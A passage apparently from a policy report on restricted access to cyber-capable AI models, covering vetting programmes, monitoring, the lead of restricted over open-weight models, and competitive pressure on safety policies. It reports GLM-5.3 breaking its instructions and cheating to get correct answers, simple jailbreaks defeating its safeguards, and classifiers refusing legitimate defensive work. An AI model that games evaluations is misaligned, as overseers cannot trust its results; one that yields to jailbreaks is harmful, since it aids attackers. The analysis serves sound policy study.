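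It also asks Red Team applicants to attest to several protections of their own, including background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic can enforce some of its requirements through its software, for example by limiting how long the digital keys that programs use to reach the model remain valid. It has to rely more on the applicant's word for background checks.

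Applicants cannot resolve every concern with better paperwork, because Anthropic also considers the laws an applicant operates under, the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic is more cautious in those cases. The US government takes part in reviewing each new applicant for Specialized Access.

The main terms in early December 2026 were:

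| | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI: Daybreak | Google DeepMind: Fairwind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals for Defense; organisations for all three tiers | Individuals for Blue; organisations for Blue and Red | Organisations |
| Models | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 in every tier | Blue: fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models. Red: also on newer general models, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval | Gemini models for cyber work, with CodeMender |
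| Checks | Identity or business registration; evidence of testing work for Red Team; review with the US government for Specialized | Identity or business verification, then OpenAI's own assessment | Security history and record of ethical operations |
| Who can use it once approved | No default limit for Defense; up to 75 people for Red Team and 25 for Specialized | People and projects that the organisation's administrators enable | Internal cybersecurity, incident response and penetration-testing teams |
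| Work for customers | Separate approval for each service or product | Only through a partner programme | No sharing or resale of model access |

### Monitoring and the loss of access

Since an identity check cannot show what a person intends, the developers also monitor what approved users do. Automated systems look for signs of misuse, and at Anthropic people review what the systems flag. To review a conversation, the developer generally needs a record of it.

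This conflicts with zero data retention, under which the developer keeps no copy of what a customer sends or receives. A company might want zero retention because it especially doesn't want details of its unfixed flaws to leak. At first, organisations with zero retention could not join Anthropic's programme, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an early application form. The coding tool Cursor, which offers Claude models, switched off zero retention for requests to the versions with relaxed cyber safeguards, according to Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards*.

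Anthropic now keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days by default, but customers in the programme who already had zero retention can keep that arrangement. *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* describes a system Anthropic is gradually introducing for other customers, which stores the records in cloud infrastructure the customer controls and checks them there automatically. OpenAI arranges zero retention separately from Daybreak approval, and organisations that combine zero retention with GPT-6 Cyber generally have to set up an additional safety process. These compromises are reasonable but take time to set up. On Amazon's Bedrock service, which doesn't yet support human review of flagged conversations, only customers with an existing exemption can use Anthropic's programme.

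Approved users can lose access. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw it at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and it may also remove users who use the model for customers without approval. If a company lets too many people into the Red Team or Specialized tier through Anthropic's developer console, every workspace loses access until the number is within the limit. An individual OpenAI user who turns off the required account security, or no longer has a qualifying hardware key, can lose approval and then must verify their identity again. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days.

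### Results without the model

Developers can avoid much of this vetting by giving users only a model's outputs. Anthropic argued in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the risk is highest when a user can steer the model directly, and much lower when the user can only receive something specific, such as a patch or a security alert.

On this reasoning, Anthropic began running Claude Security, its code-scanning product, on Mythos 5 in August and opened it to customers on its Enterprise plan. The customer selects the code to scan, and the model lists each flaw it finds with a type, a severity rating, a confidence rating and a suggested fix. A person must approve every patch. Customers who want to work on a fix interactively must use a model their account already allows, so access to the scans does not let them ask Mythos for an exploit.

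The protection is partial, since an intruder could load somebody else's program into the scanner and use the list of flaws. Anthropic intends the tool for code that customers own. An intruder who gets past that rule still has to write the exploit, which is a real obstacle for someone who needed the scanner to find the flaws.

Security firms can pass on results to clients in a similar way. Under Anthropic's terms for a managed service, the firm's staff operate Claude and review the results, and the client receives a finished report or repaired code. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw answers, but not yet for products that let customers prompt it. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a comparable scheme in which partners such as Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco keep access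 to the model and use it on their clients' behalf.

### Three applicants

A large bank has the easiest time with these programmes. OpenAI listed US Bank among the early participants in Trusted Access. Suppose a similar bank applies to Anthropic. Its security department can expect a decision on Defense Access in about two days. Its in-house testers can prove their skill with certificates and an annual report. They may wait two weeks or more for Red Team Access, but they can use Defense Access in the meantime. If Red Team Access still blocks the work of the few who test systems that move money between banks, they can apply for the Specialized tier. The bank may have to negotiate over data retention, but it has lawyers and an account manager who can handle this.

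A freelance researcher in an unsupported country may not get past the first step. OpenAI offers Daybreak only in some regions and cannot approve applicants elsewhere. According to Anthropic's guidance on identity checks, the company may ban an account after verification if its owner created it from an unsupported location. A researcher who truthfully proves their location could therefore lose the access they already had, though they can appeal. Google's programme is for organisations. The researcher is left with open-weight models, which come without any of these checks.

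Living in a supported country does not guarantee that an applicant will pass identity verification. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a discussion on OpenAI's user forum, an applicant in Saudi Arabia reported about ten failed attempts with an ID card and a passport. The applicant said Saudi Arabia was on OpenAI's list of supported countries. The reason for the failures is unclear from the post.

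A hospital without security staff may struggle to get and use a restricted model, even though developers want to help it. Flynn names healthcare among Google's priorities, and Anthropic says that Defense Access suits most operators of critical infrastructure. But somebody at the hospital has to complete the application, confirm that the hospital protects its logins properly, decide who gets access and act on what the model finds. Google also restricts its cyber model to internal cybersecurity, incident response and penetration-testing teams, so a hospital without such a team could meet every other condition and still have nobody allowed to use it.

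Claude Security is also a poor fit for hospitals, because they mostly run software that other companies wrote and usually have little code of their own to scan. They are better off with a security firm that uses a restricted model on their behalf, and both Anthropic and OpenAI recommend something like this. Anthropic says the fastest way to reach the people who defend hospitals and utilities is through the tools they already run, which is probably right for hospitals that already pay for such tools.

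### Defenders the programmes turn away

By August, many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged at the time that its classifiers could block legitimate defensive work. The blocks had frustrated penetration testers since at least April. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a practitioner describes running into Claude's new guardrails while using it for research, and argues that AI greatly speeds up the work of red teams, which imitate attackers to test an organisation's defences.

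Approval reduces these blocks but doesn't end them. Anthropic warns approved users that they may still meet refusals for work their tier allows. OpenAI tells organisations that it may refuse some higher-risk tasks even after they switch on Daybreak, and advises them to start with a small defensive job. It is hard to say how often models wrongly refuse honest users, because the complaints come from individuals who had a bad experience, and OpenAI's completion rates measure how often a model carried out a request, not how often it refused an honest person.

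Some defenders lose access through administrative faults. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user who had been in OpenAI's programme since April wrote that their work email account could not use the new security settings. Support suggested a personal account, but OpenAI rejected it after the user had completed the identity check, according to the same post. Another user reported in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) that their access disappeared on 19 August, a day after they had last used it. OpenAI has since admitted that it removed some individual Blue accounts while correcting a technical issue in its verification process. It apologised, but asked the affected users to reapply under the current rules and did not promise to readmit them.

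Anthropic and OpenAI deliberately restrict independent offensive researchers. Anthropic limits them to Defense Access and reserves exploit development for Red Team Access. OpenAI limits them to Daybreak Blue. When OpenAI introduced the Blue and Red tiers in August, it said both were open to approved individuals. Individuals can no longer apply for Red, though OpenAI has made some exceptions.

The companies have a reasonable argument for favouring organisations, which have more to lose than individuals from misusing the model and can supervise their staff and control their devices. But the rules are stricter for independent researchers than the 2025 report on differential access proposed, and they turn away people who find serious flaws on their own while admitting companies with the right certificates.

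The line between individual researchers and firms is somewhat arbitrary. A researcher who registers a testing firm can apply to Anthropic for Red Team Access with a single recent CVE credit in the firm's name. Anthropic does not promise to approve such a firm, and the owner would have to attest to staff background checks even if they were the only employee.

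## How far restricted models are ahead, and for how long

A freelance researcher rejected by every access programme can still download an open-weight model, and so can a criminal. How much the restriction limits either of them depends on how much better the restricted model is than open-weight models. This gap is the capability lead, measured either in ability or in months. Defenders' head start is the time they have a capability before attackers have an equal one, and it cannot last longer than the lead.

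### Attacks on a simulated company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some of the most detailed measurements, using two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag task, a model has to break into one small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In a cyber range, it has to carry out an attack from beginning to end on a simulated network of many computers.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives results for capture-the-flag tasks and a cyber range. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The range, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines, and the attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model started with access to the network and could process up to 100 million tokens (word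 fragments) per attempt. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial plant. It got stuck in the range's ordinary office computers, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be luck, but the newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower.

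These networks were easier targets than most real ones because they had no human defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once someone had given it access to their networks. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would take. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both beat that trend, but AISI could not tell by how much because the test had become too easy. It contained only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. It is therefore hardest to measure the lead of the models that developers are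 most inclined to restrict.

Epoch AI tried to avoid this problem by combining about fifteen cyber tests, including some harder new ones, into a single index. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend for the best models, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of the tests in the index measure how well a model builds exploits, so the estimate is weaker evidence of the model's lead in finding flaws.

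### Two disputed results

Critics have questioned some of the evidence for Mythos Preview's abilities. In one Anthropic test, the model tried to turn bugs in Firefox into exploits, and in 72.4% of attempts it became able to run any instructions it chose. An older model, Opus 4.6, had found the bugs, so the test did not measure discovery. The test also used a stand-in for Firefox that lacked some of the browser's protections. Anthropic acknowledged in its report that nearly all the successes came from the same two bugs, which had already been patched. Without those two, the success rate fell below 5%.

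The criticism is fair, and Anthropic disclosed the facts behind it. The test showed that the model could pick the two most promising bugs from a larger set and exploit them reliably, but not that it could exploit most browser bugs. The result was still worrying because an attacker may need only one bug, but 72.4% is a poor estimate of the share of browser flaws that have become dangerous.

Tests with a wider range of flaws are more informative because their results don't depend on luck with one or two bugs. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and leaves the standard protections on. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that the most capable models used an average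 of 20 of the 41 flaws to run any instructions they chose.

The second dispute is about finding flaws. The startup AISLE gave eight small open-weight models the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight recognised one of the headline flaws. One of the models, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, cost 11 cents per million tokens.

But recognising a flaw in a chosen piece of code is much easier than finding it in a whole program. Suppose the clinic's program from earlier consists of 10,000 small pieces, and only the one that copies the sender's name has a flaw. Whoever hands that piece to a model has already done most of the search, while a model searching alone has to examine all 10,000. If it always recognises the real flaw but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound pieces, it will produce one true report and about 500 false ones, and somebody has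 to check them all. A test that contains only flawed code doesn't measure false alarms, so a model that called everything dangerous would get a perfect score. An extract also leaves out the rest of the program, which may already reject names that are too long.

AISLE's result still has some value, because Anthropic's own search also gave each copy of the model a single file to start from, and a defender could run a cheap model over every piece of code and use a stronger one to check the alarms. After reviewing the public evidence, Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. It thought Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding them were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which ones mattered. The large number of findings in spring 2026 may have come partly from spending, since Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the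 model.

The second of these advantages is doubtful. By September, the security researcher Patrick Garrity had found that Mythos rated about 90% of the bugs it found as high severity, while the maintainers of the affected projects rated closer to 60% that way.

The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, gained very little from Mythos Preview. They had already used several AI scanners, and the model found one new flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Curl is an unusually hard case, and the model would probably have found more flaws in a neglected program.

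On this evidence, Anthropic's lead in April was large in building exploits but much smaller in finding flaws. Defenders outside Project Glasswing could have found many of the same flaws with older models if they had the money and the staff to check the results. They had more trouble proving which flaws were dangerous.

### How quickly rivals caught up

By 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI had also tested GPT-5.5. Summarising the result, Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, wrote that the model was comparable to Mythos but already available to anyone. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as many as the first version of Mythos Preview, and according to The Decoder it did slightly better than Mythos on isolated expert tasks. Judged by these tests, Anthropic's lead over its closest rival lasted about three weeks.

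This estimate of the lead is probably too short. Epoch AI points out that some early comparisons used the weaker version of Mythos Preview, whereas Glasswing partners had the stronger one. In Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 was only 2 to 3 months ahead of trend, which implies that Mythos Preview led it by 4 or 5 months. The two models' uncertainty ranges overlap, so the true gap could be considerably smaller or larger.

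According to UK AISI and CAISI, four publicly released closed models (those whose developers keep the parameters private) had completed The Last Ones by the summer. The best two did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The two bodies ran their joint tests without safeguards that the companies leave on for the public, so attackers did not gain all of this ability.

The gap between a developer's restricted models and its ordinary ones can close quickly too. In November 2026 Anthropic published these results:

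| Model | CVE Rediscovery | CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 (November) | 89.6% | 76.3% |
| Opus 5.5, without safeguards | 81.3% | 67.6% |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | 78.3% | 61.7% |

Judging by its name, CVE Rediscovery tests whether a model can find flaws that already have public CVE numbers. CyScenarioBench, from the security-testing firm Irregular, consists of complete attack scenarios. Opus 5.5 belongs to a lower-ranking series than Mythos, but it beat the September version of Mythos on both tests less than two months after that version came out. In such a case, the safeguards on the ordinary model are the main thing keeping the public from using capabilities that approved users have, so the restriction is only as effective as those safeguards.

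These figures come from the models' own developer. The CVE test may also overstate the abilities of all three models if their training data described some of the flaws. Anthropic lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber at 61% on CyScenarioBench, but notes that each company's score comes from different tasks, so the score is weak evidence that OpenAI is behind.

### The lag of open-weight models

The time open-weight models take to match a restricted model is a better guide to how long the restriction keeps a capability from attackers than the time rival closed models take. A closed model can have safeguards, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

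AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding an older closed model with about the same score as the open-weight model and counting the months between their release dates. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The best open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. It matched Opus 4.6, released in February, on 70 short tasks, but only Opus 4.5, released the previous November, on the cyber ranges. AISI gives the range results less weight because it has few ranges and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

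If the length of task the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means that the best closed models can handle tasks about two to three times as long as the best open-weight models can. But open-weight models are often much cheaper. A full 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. An attacker with a fixed budget can therefore make up for some of a cheaper model's lack of skill by running more attempts.

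Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, followed in July. UK AISI and CAISI found that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the range once in ten attempts. It fully exploited none of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, compared with an average of 20 for the best models.

Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos on some tests in August. The company reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, just above Mythos 5 at 83.8%, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. But in CyberGym a model is given a description of a known flaw and only has to produce an input that crashes the program, and Epoch AI had already suspected in June that the test was too easy to separate the best models. GLM-5.3 was still clearly behind at building exploits, scoring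 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0% for Mythos 5, though it was much closer than GLM-5.2, which had scored 24% in the government tests.

Scores like these also need checking for cheating, which can make a model look more skilled than it is. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could carry out multi-stage attacks, but that in separate tests it broke its instructions and cheated to get correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

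In October, Epoch AI's researchers estimated a somewhat longer lag than AISI had in July. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced the finding in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October. Six to seven months before that would be late March or April, around the time Anthropic revealed Mythos Preview.

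The latest measurement, from 8 December, is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It used three new ranges with stronger security to compare Moonshot's newest model, whose weights came out in November, with the Mythos model from June. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the first range, a small company network, ran antivirus software on every machine and no longer allowed weaker ways of logging in. Kimi completed the attack there in 3 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5, with its safeguards off, completed it in 2. Kimi also completed a harder version once, which Mythos 5 never did. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) adds that each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42.

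These differences are far too small to show that Kimi is better, and the networks still had no human defenders. But earlier estimates of the lag compared open-weight models with closed models that anyone could buy access to. Here, an open-weight model matched one that its developer had restricted. Kimi refused none of the tasks, so AISI did not have to modify or jailbreak it.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Lag on cyber tests |
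|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | Several | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4 months to the model's release, 5 to its weights |

AISI thinks the gap has broadly held since July, while the models that anyone can download have become more skilled. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete AISI's hardest range, but two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had done so by early December. A developer that keeps improving its models can therefore stay about half a year ahead indefinitely, although it cannot keep any particular level of skill to itself for much longer than that.

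A model well behind the best is good enough for some attacks. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox fixes into working exploits before the fixes reached users. The model succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Restricting Mythos does nothing to prevent this kind of attack now, but faster updates would help a great deal.

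### Copying, theft and resale

Competitors can also shorten a lead through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 accused foreign companies of doing this in secret, but said that the distilled models did not match the full performance of the original and only appeared comparable on select tests. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) replied a day later that this had been true a few months before but no longer always was, and gave the cyber skills of an earlier GLM model as an example.

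Kimi K3's results in July fitted the memorandum's view better. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain why the model did poorly at exploits. This is plausible, because developers who distill another model can train only on the answers they can get from it, and restricted access and safeguards keep most advanced exploits out of reach. If so, restricting access also slows imitators. But Kimi K3.1 Pro's performance a few months later suggests that the obstacle is temporary or that Moonshot found another way to teach the skill.

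Theft of a restricted model's parameters would end its lead faster. The thief would have a permanent copy, and the developer could neither monitor its use nor withdraw it. This is similar to an open-weight release, except that only the thief benefits unless they share the file. Defenders might not know that they had lost their head start.

Resold access, where someone sells the use of a legitimate or stolen account, is easier to stop because the developer can close the account once it notices. The buyer also gets only what the account allows, so an account approved for exploit writing would be worth much more to a criminal than an ordinary one with the usual safeguards. This is one reason the access programmes use hardware keys and staff limits.

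On 21 April Bloomberg News reported that a few members of a private group on the chat service Discord had been using Mythos Preview since the day it was announced, although access was supposed to be limited to about 50 carefully chosen organisations. They reportedly got in using details from a data breach at Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with people to help train their models. The group did not take a copy of the model, so Anthropic could still cut off their access.

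### Anthropic's forecast

Anthropic forecast on 2 June that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models, possibly without safeguards, within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Security agencies from the five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance similarly warned that month that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated "in months, not years", according to The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026).

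On 29 September, less than four months after Anthropic's forecast, its researchers wrote that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived" (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). They found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same tricks failed against the Claude models they tested.

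Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells a competing product and had defended its restrictions by predicting such a release. CAISI, a more independent source, had also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment published on 17 September. But that ranking does not establish that GLM-5.3 equalled Mythos, and its ExploitBench scores were still well behind those of Mythos 5. A stricter reader might therefore date the arrival to November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

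Whichever date is used, the forecast was roughly right about what mattered most, though its timeline was slightly too long. An open-weight model of about this class, with weak or absent safeguards, became available five or six months after the first Glasswing partners got access, or a little over seven months by the stricter test. The forecast's claim about "many other AI companies" is harder to defend, because by early December published tests supported it only for OpenAI, Moonshot and, with some doubt, Z.ai.

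Z.ai's attempt at a head start was much shorter. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, then released them under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. Two weeks is enough to fix some urgent flaws, but hardly enough for hospitals and power companies to install the fixes.

Defenders had less time with Mythos than these dates suggest. Most Glasswing partners joined only in June, and within days the export control directive suspended the newest models for everyone. A partner that joined in June had perhaps three months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed ones in 2027.

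### Attacks in autumn 2026

People who disagree about restriction made different predictions about what would happen when the lead ended. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been open-weight in April. Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold and that, more than a month later, there was little public evidence of much change. What some people called "Black October" followed, with a wave of critical flaws in widely used software and more reports of hacks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by the earlier argument, but was nervous about it and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period.

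Some of the rise in newly disclosed flaws comes from defenders finding them, as Project Glasswing intended, so the rise is not a measure of attacks. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations published 262% more high-severity and critical flaws in May than their 2025 average, long before the weights of GLM-5.3 were available. A higher count can mean better or worse security, depending on how quickly people install the patches.

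The evidence about actual attacks is thinner. Lambert mentions a suspected theft of billions in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance in late October, but says the industry has been hacked too often to be a good indicator of new harm. Lambert also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who respond to break-ins were strained, and takes this as a sign that the system was working. In Lambert's view, the chaos some people had predicted was still confined to companies running large digital products at the end of October, though that could change.

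One reason for the delay may be that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Lambert points out that to use one like Epoch AI's Firefox exploit, an intruder still has to plant a website that carries it.

Supporters of restriction can argue that the events of October show it worked, since the first Glasswing partners had months to fix flaws before anyone could download GLM-5.3. Sceptics can argue that criminals never had much use for Mythos. The events are consistent with both views, because nobody knows what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

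To judge whether restricting a model delayed a particular attack, investigators would need to know which model the intruder used and whether a patch for the flaw was already available. If the intruder ran an open-weight model on their own computer, its developer would have no record of the use, and even a careful investigation might not identify the model.

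## How commercial competition weakens or reshapes restriction

A developer that restricts a model gives up sales every month. The restriction prevents some break-ins, but only until attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere. Competition may therefore lead a company to release within weeks a model that it would otherwise have held back for a long time, even if its managers care just as much about the harm.

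### When withholding pays

A simple formula shows how this works. The value to a company of withholding a model for H months is

w·b·min(H, T) − c·H

Here b is the harm that the restriction prevents each month, minus the harm from break-ins that excluded defenders would have stopped with the model. The company counts only a share, w, of that harm, because most of the harm from a break-in at a hospital, for example, falls on the hospital and its patients. T is the number of months until a rival offers the same capability. The formula uses min(H, T), the smaller of H and T, because withholding the model prevents no further harm once the rival has released its own. The revenue the company loses each month is c.

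Suppose b is 10 and c is 4, in millions of dollars. (The numbers are invented.)

| Share of harm counted (w) | Months until a rival (T) | Months withheld (H) | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 80 − 32 = 48 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 20 − 32 = −12 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 − 8 = 12 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 8 | 24 − 32 = −8 |

A company that counts all the harm does best to withhold the model until a rival matches it, then release it. If the rival catches up after two months but the company still withholds the model for the eight months it planned, it ends up worse off than if it had never withheld it. A company that counts only 30% of the harm gains 3 and loses 4 in every month of withholding, so any restriction leaves it worse off, however far ahead it is.

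The formula omits several factors. A company would count more of the harm if victims could sue it. A reputation for caution may attract customers and staff, or put them off. A regulator can forbid a profitable release. The company may also earn money by selling the restricted model to selected customers, which lowers c. Finally, a rival's release wipes out the whole benefit in the formula, but the rival's own safeguards would preserve some of it.

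### The launches of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI brought out cyber-capable models in quick succession.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic | Mythos Preview | Partners chosen by Anthropic |
| 14 April | OpenAI | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted defenders, starting with a small group |
| By 30 April | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Anyone, with safeguards |
| 9 June | Anthropic | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anyone, with safeguards (Fable); selected defenders (Mythos) |
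| August | OpenAI | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Organisations in the Red tier |
| 1 September | Anthropic | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Anyone, with safeguards (Fable); selected defenders (Mythos) |
| By 11 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Anyone, with safeguards |
| 5 November | OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber | Some organisations in the Red tier |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Anyone, with safeguards (Fable); approved applicants (Mythos) |

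OpenAI's announcement of a wider programme a week after Project Glasswing is weak evidence that it was undercutting a rival's restriction. OpenAI had begun vetted access two months before Glasswing, and GPT-5.4-Cyber was a more permissive version of a model already on sale. The wider access also came slowly. Axios reported that OpenAI expected the vetting to take time and was not yet offering the model to US government agencies.

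GPT-5.5 mattered more, because anyone could buy it and it came close to Mythos Preview in government tests. In April Anthropic had no plan to offer Mythos Preview to the public, but on 28 May it said it expected to offer models of that class to all customers within weeks, once it had developed further safeguards. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June, about six weeks after GPT-5.5. This timing roughly fits the formula, but it also fits Anthropic's own explanation that it was waiting for safeguards, so the dates alone cannot distinguish between the two.

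The form of the release suggests that competition changed what Anthropic restricted more than whether it restricted anything. Most customers never ask for an exploit, so splitting the product into Fable and Mythos let Anthropic sell to nearly all of them while withholding the most dangerous abilities. If the split cuts the monthly loss in the example from 4 to 1, withholding the cyber capability is worthwhile even for a company that counts only 30% of the harm.

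Restricting access may also lose a developer less business than it appears to, because a developer short of computing capacity could not serve everyone anyway. The technology analysis firm ABI Research mentions Anthropic's limited capacity as a further reason for the small April release. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI ran into the same limit in September, when it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because Astra was using so much capacity.

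### Promises that depend on rivals

Before it announced Mythos, Anthropic rewrote its safety commitments, partly because of competition. The 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. The version of 24 February 2026 dropped this commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the cautious developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this had not happened yet. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

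Anthropic had other reasons too. It said that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could meet the highest security standard alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so could trigger a pause.

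Williams and Freund also point out that the old promise was weaker than many people thought. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. The policy's second version allowed weaker protections if a competitor passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund disliked the February change at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They came to think it better for Anthropic to be honest than to leave in place a promise it would probably not follow, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That worry seems reasonable, since many of those companies copied Anthropic's policy.

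Some promises in the current policy still depend on competitors. If Anthropic is clearly first to develop a "highly capable" model, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that the model is safe, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This is close to the formula's rule of withholding until T. If all its competitors have strong protections, Anthropic promises to match them. But "highly capable" means able to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams, so a model that is only very good at hacking would not qualify. Earlier versions of the policy mentioned cyber operations, though never as a formal category, and the February rewrite removed those references.

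Six weeks after dropping the pause commitment, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, although its policy did not require it to. So the formula should not be read to mean that companies restrict access only when required to.

OpenAI has said since *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

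The condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet as other developers become more careless. Once one unsafe release has made a capability available to everyone, each later release adds little to the danger. OpenAI could argue that the clause already applies, since Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the hacking tasks in the UK government's December tests.

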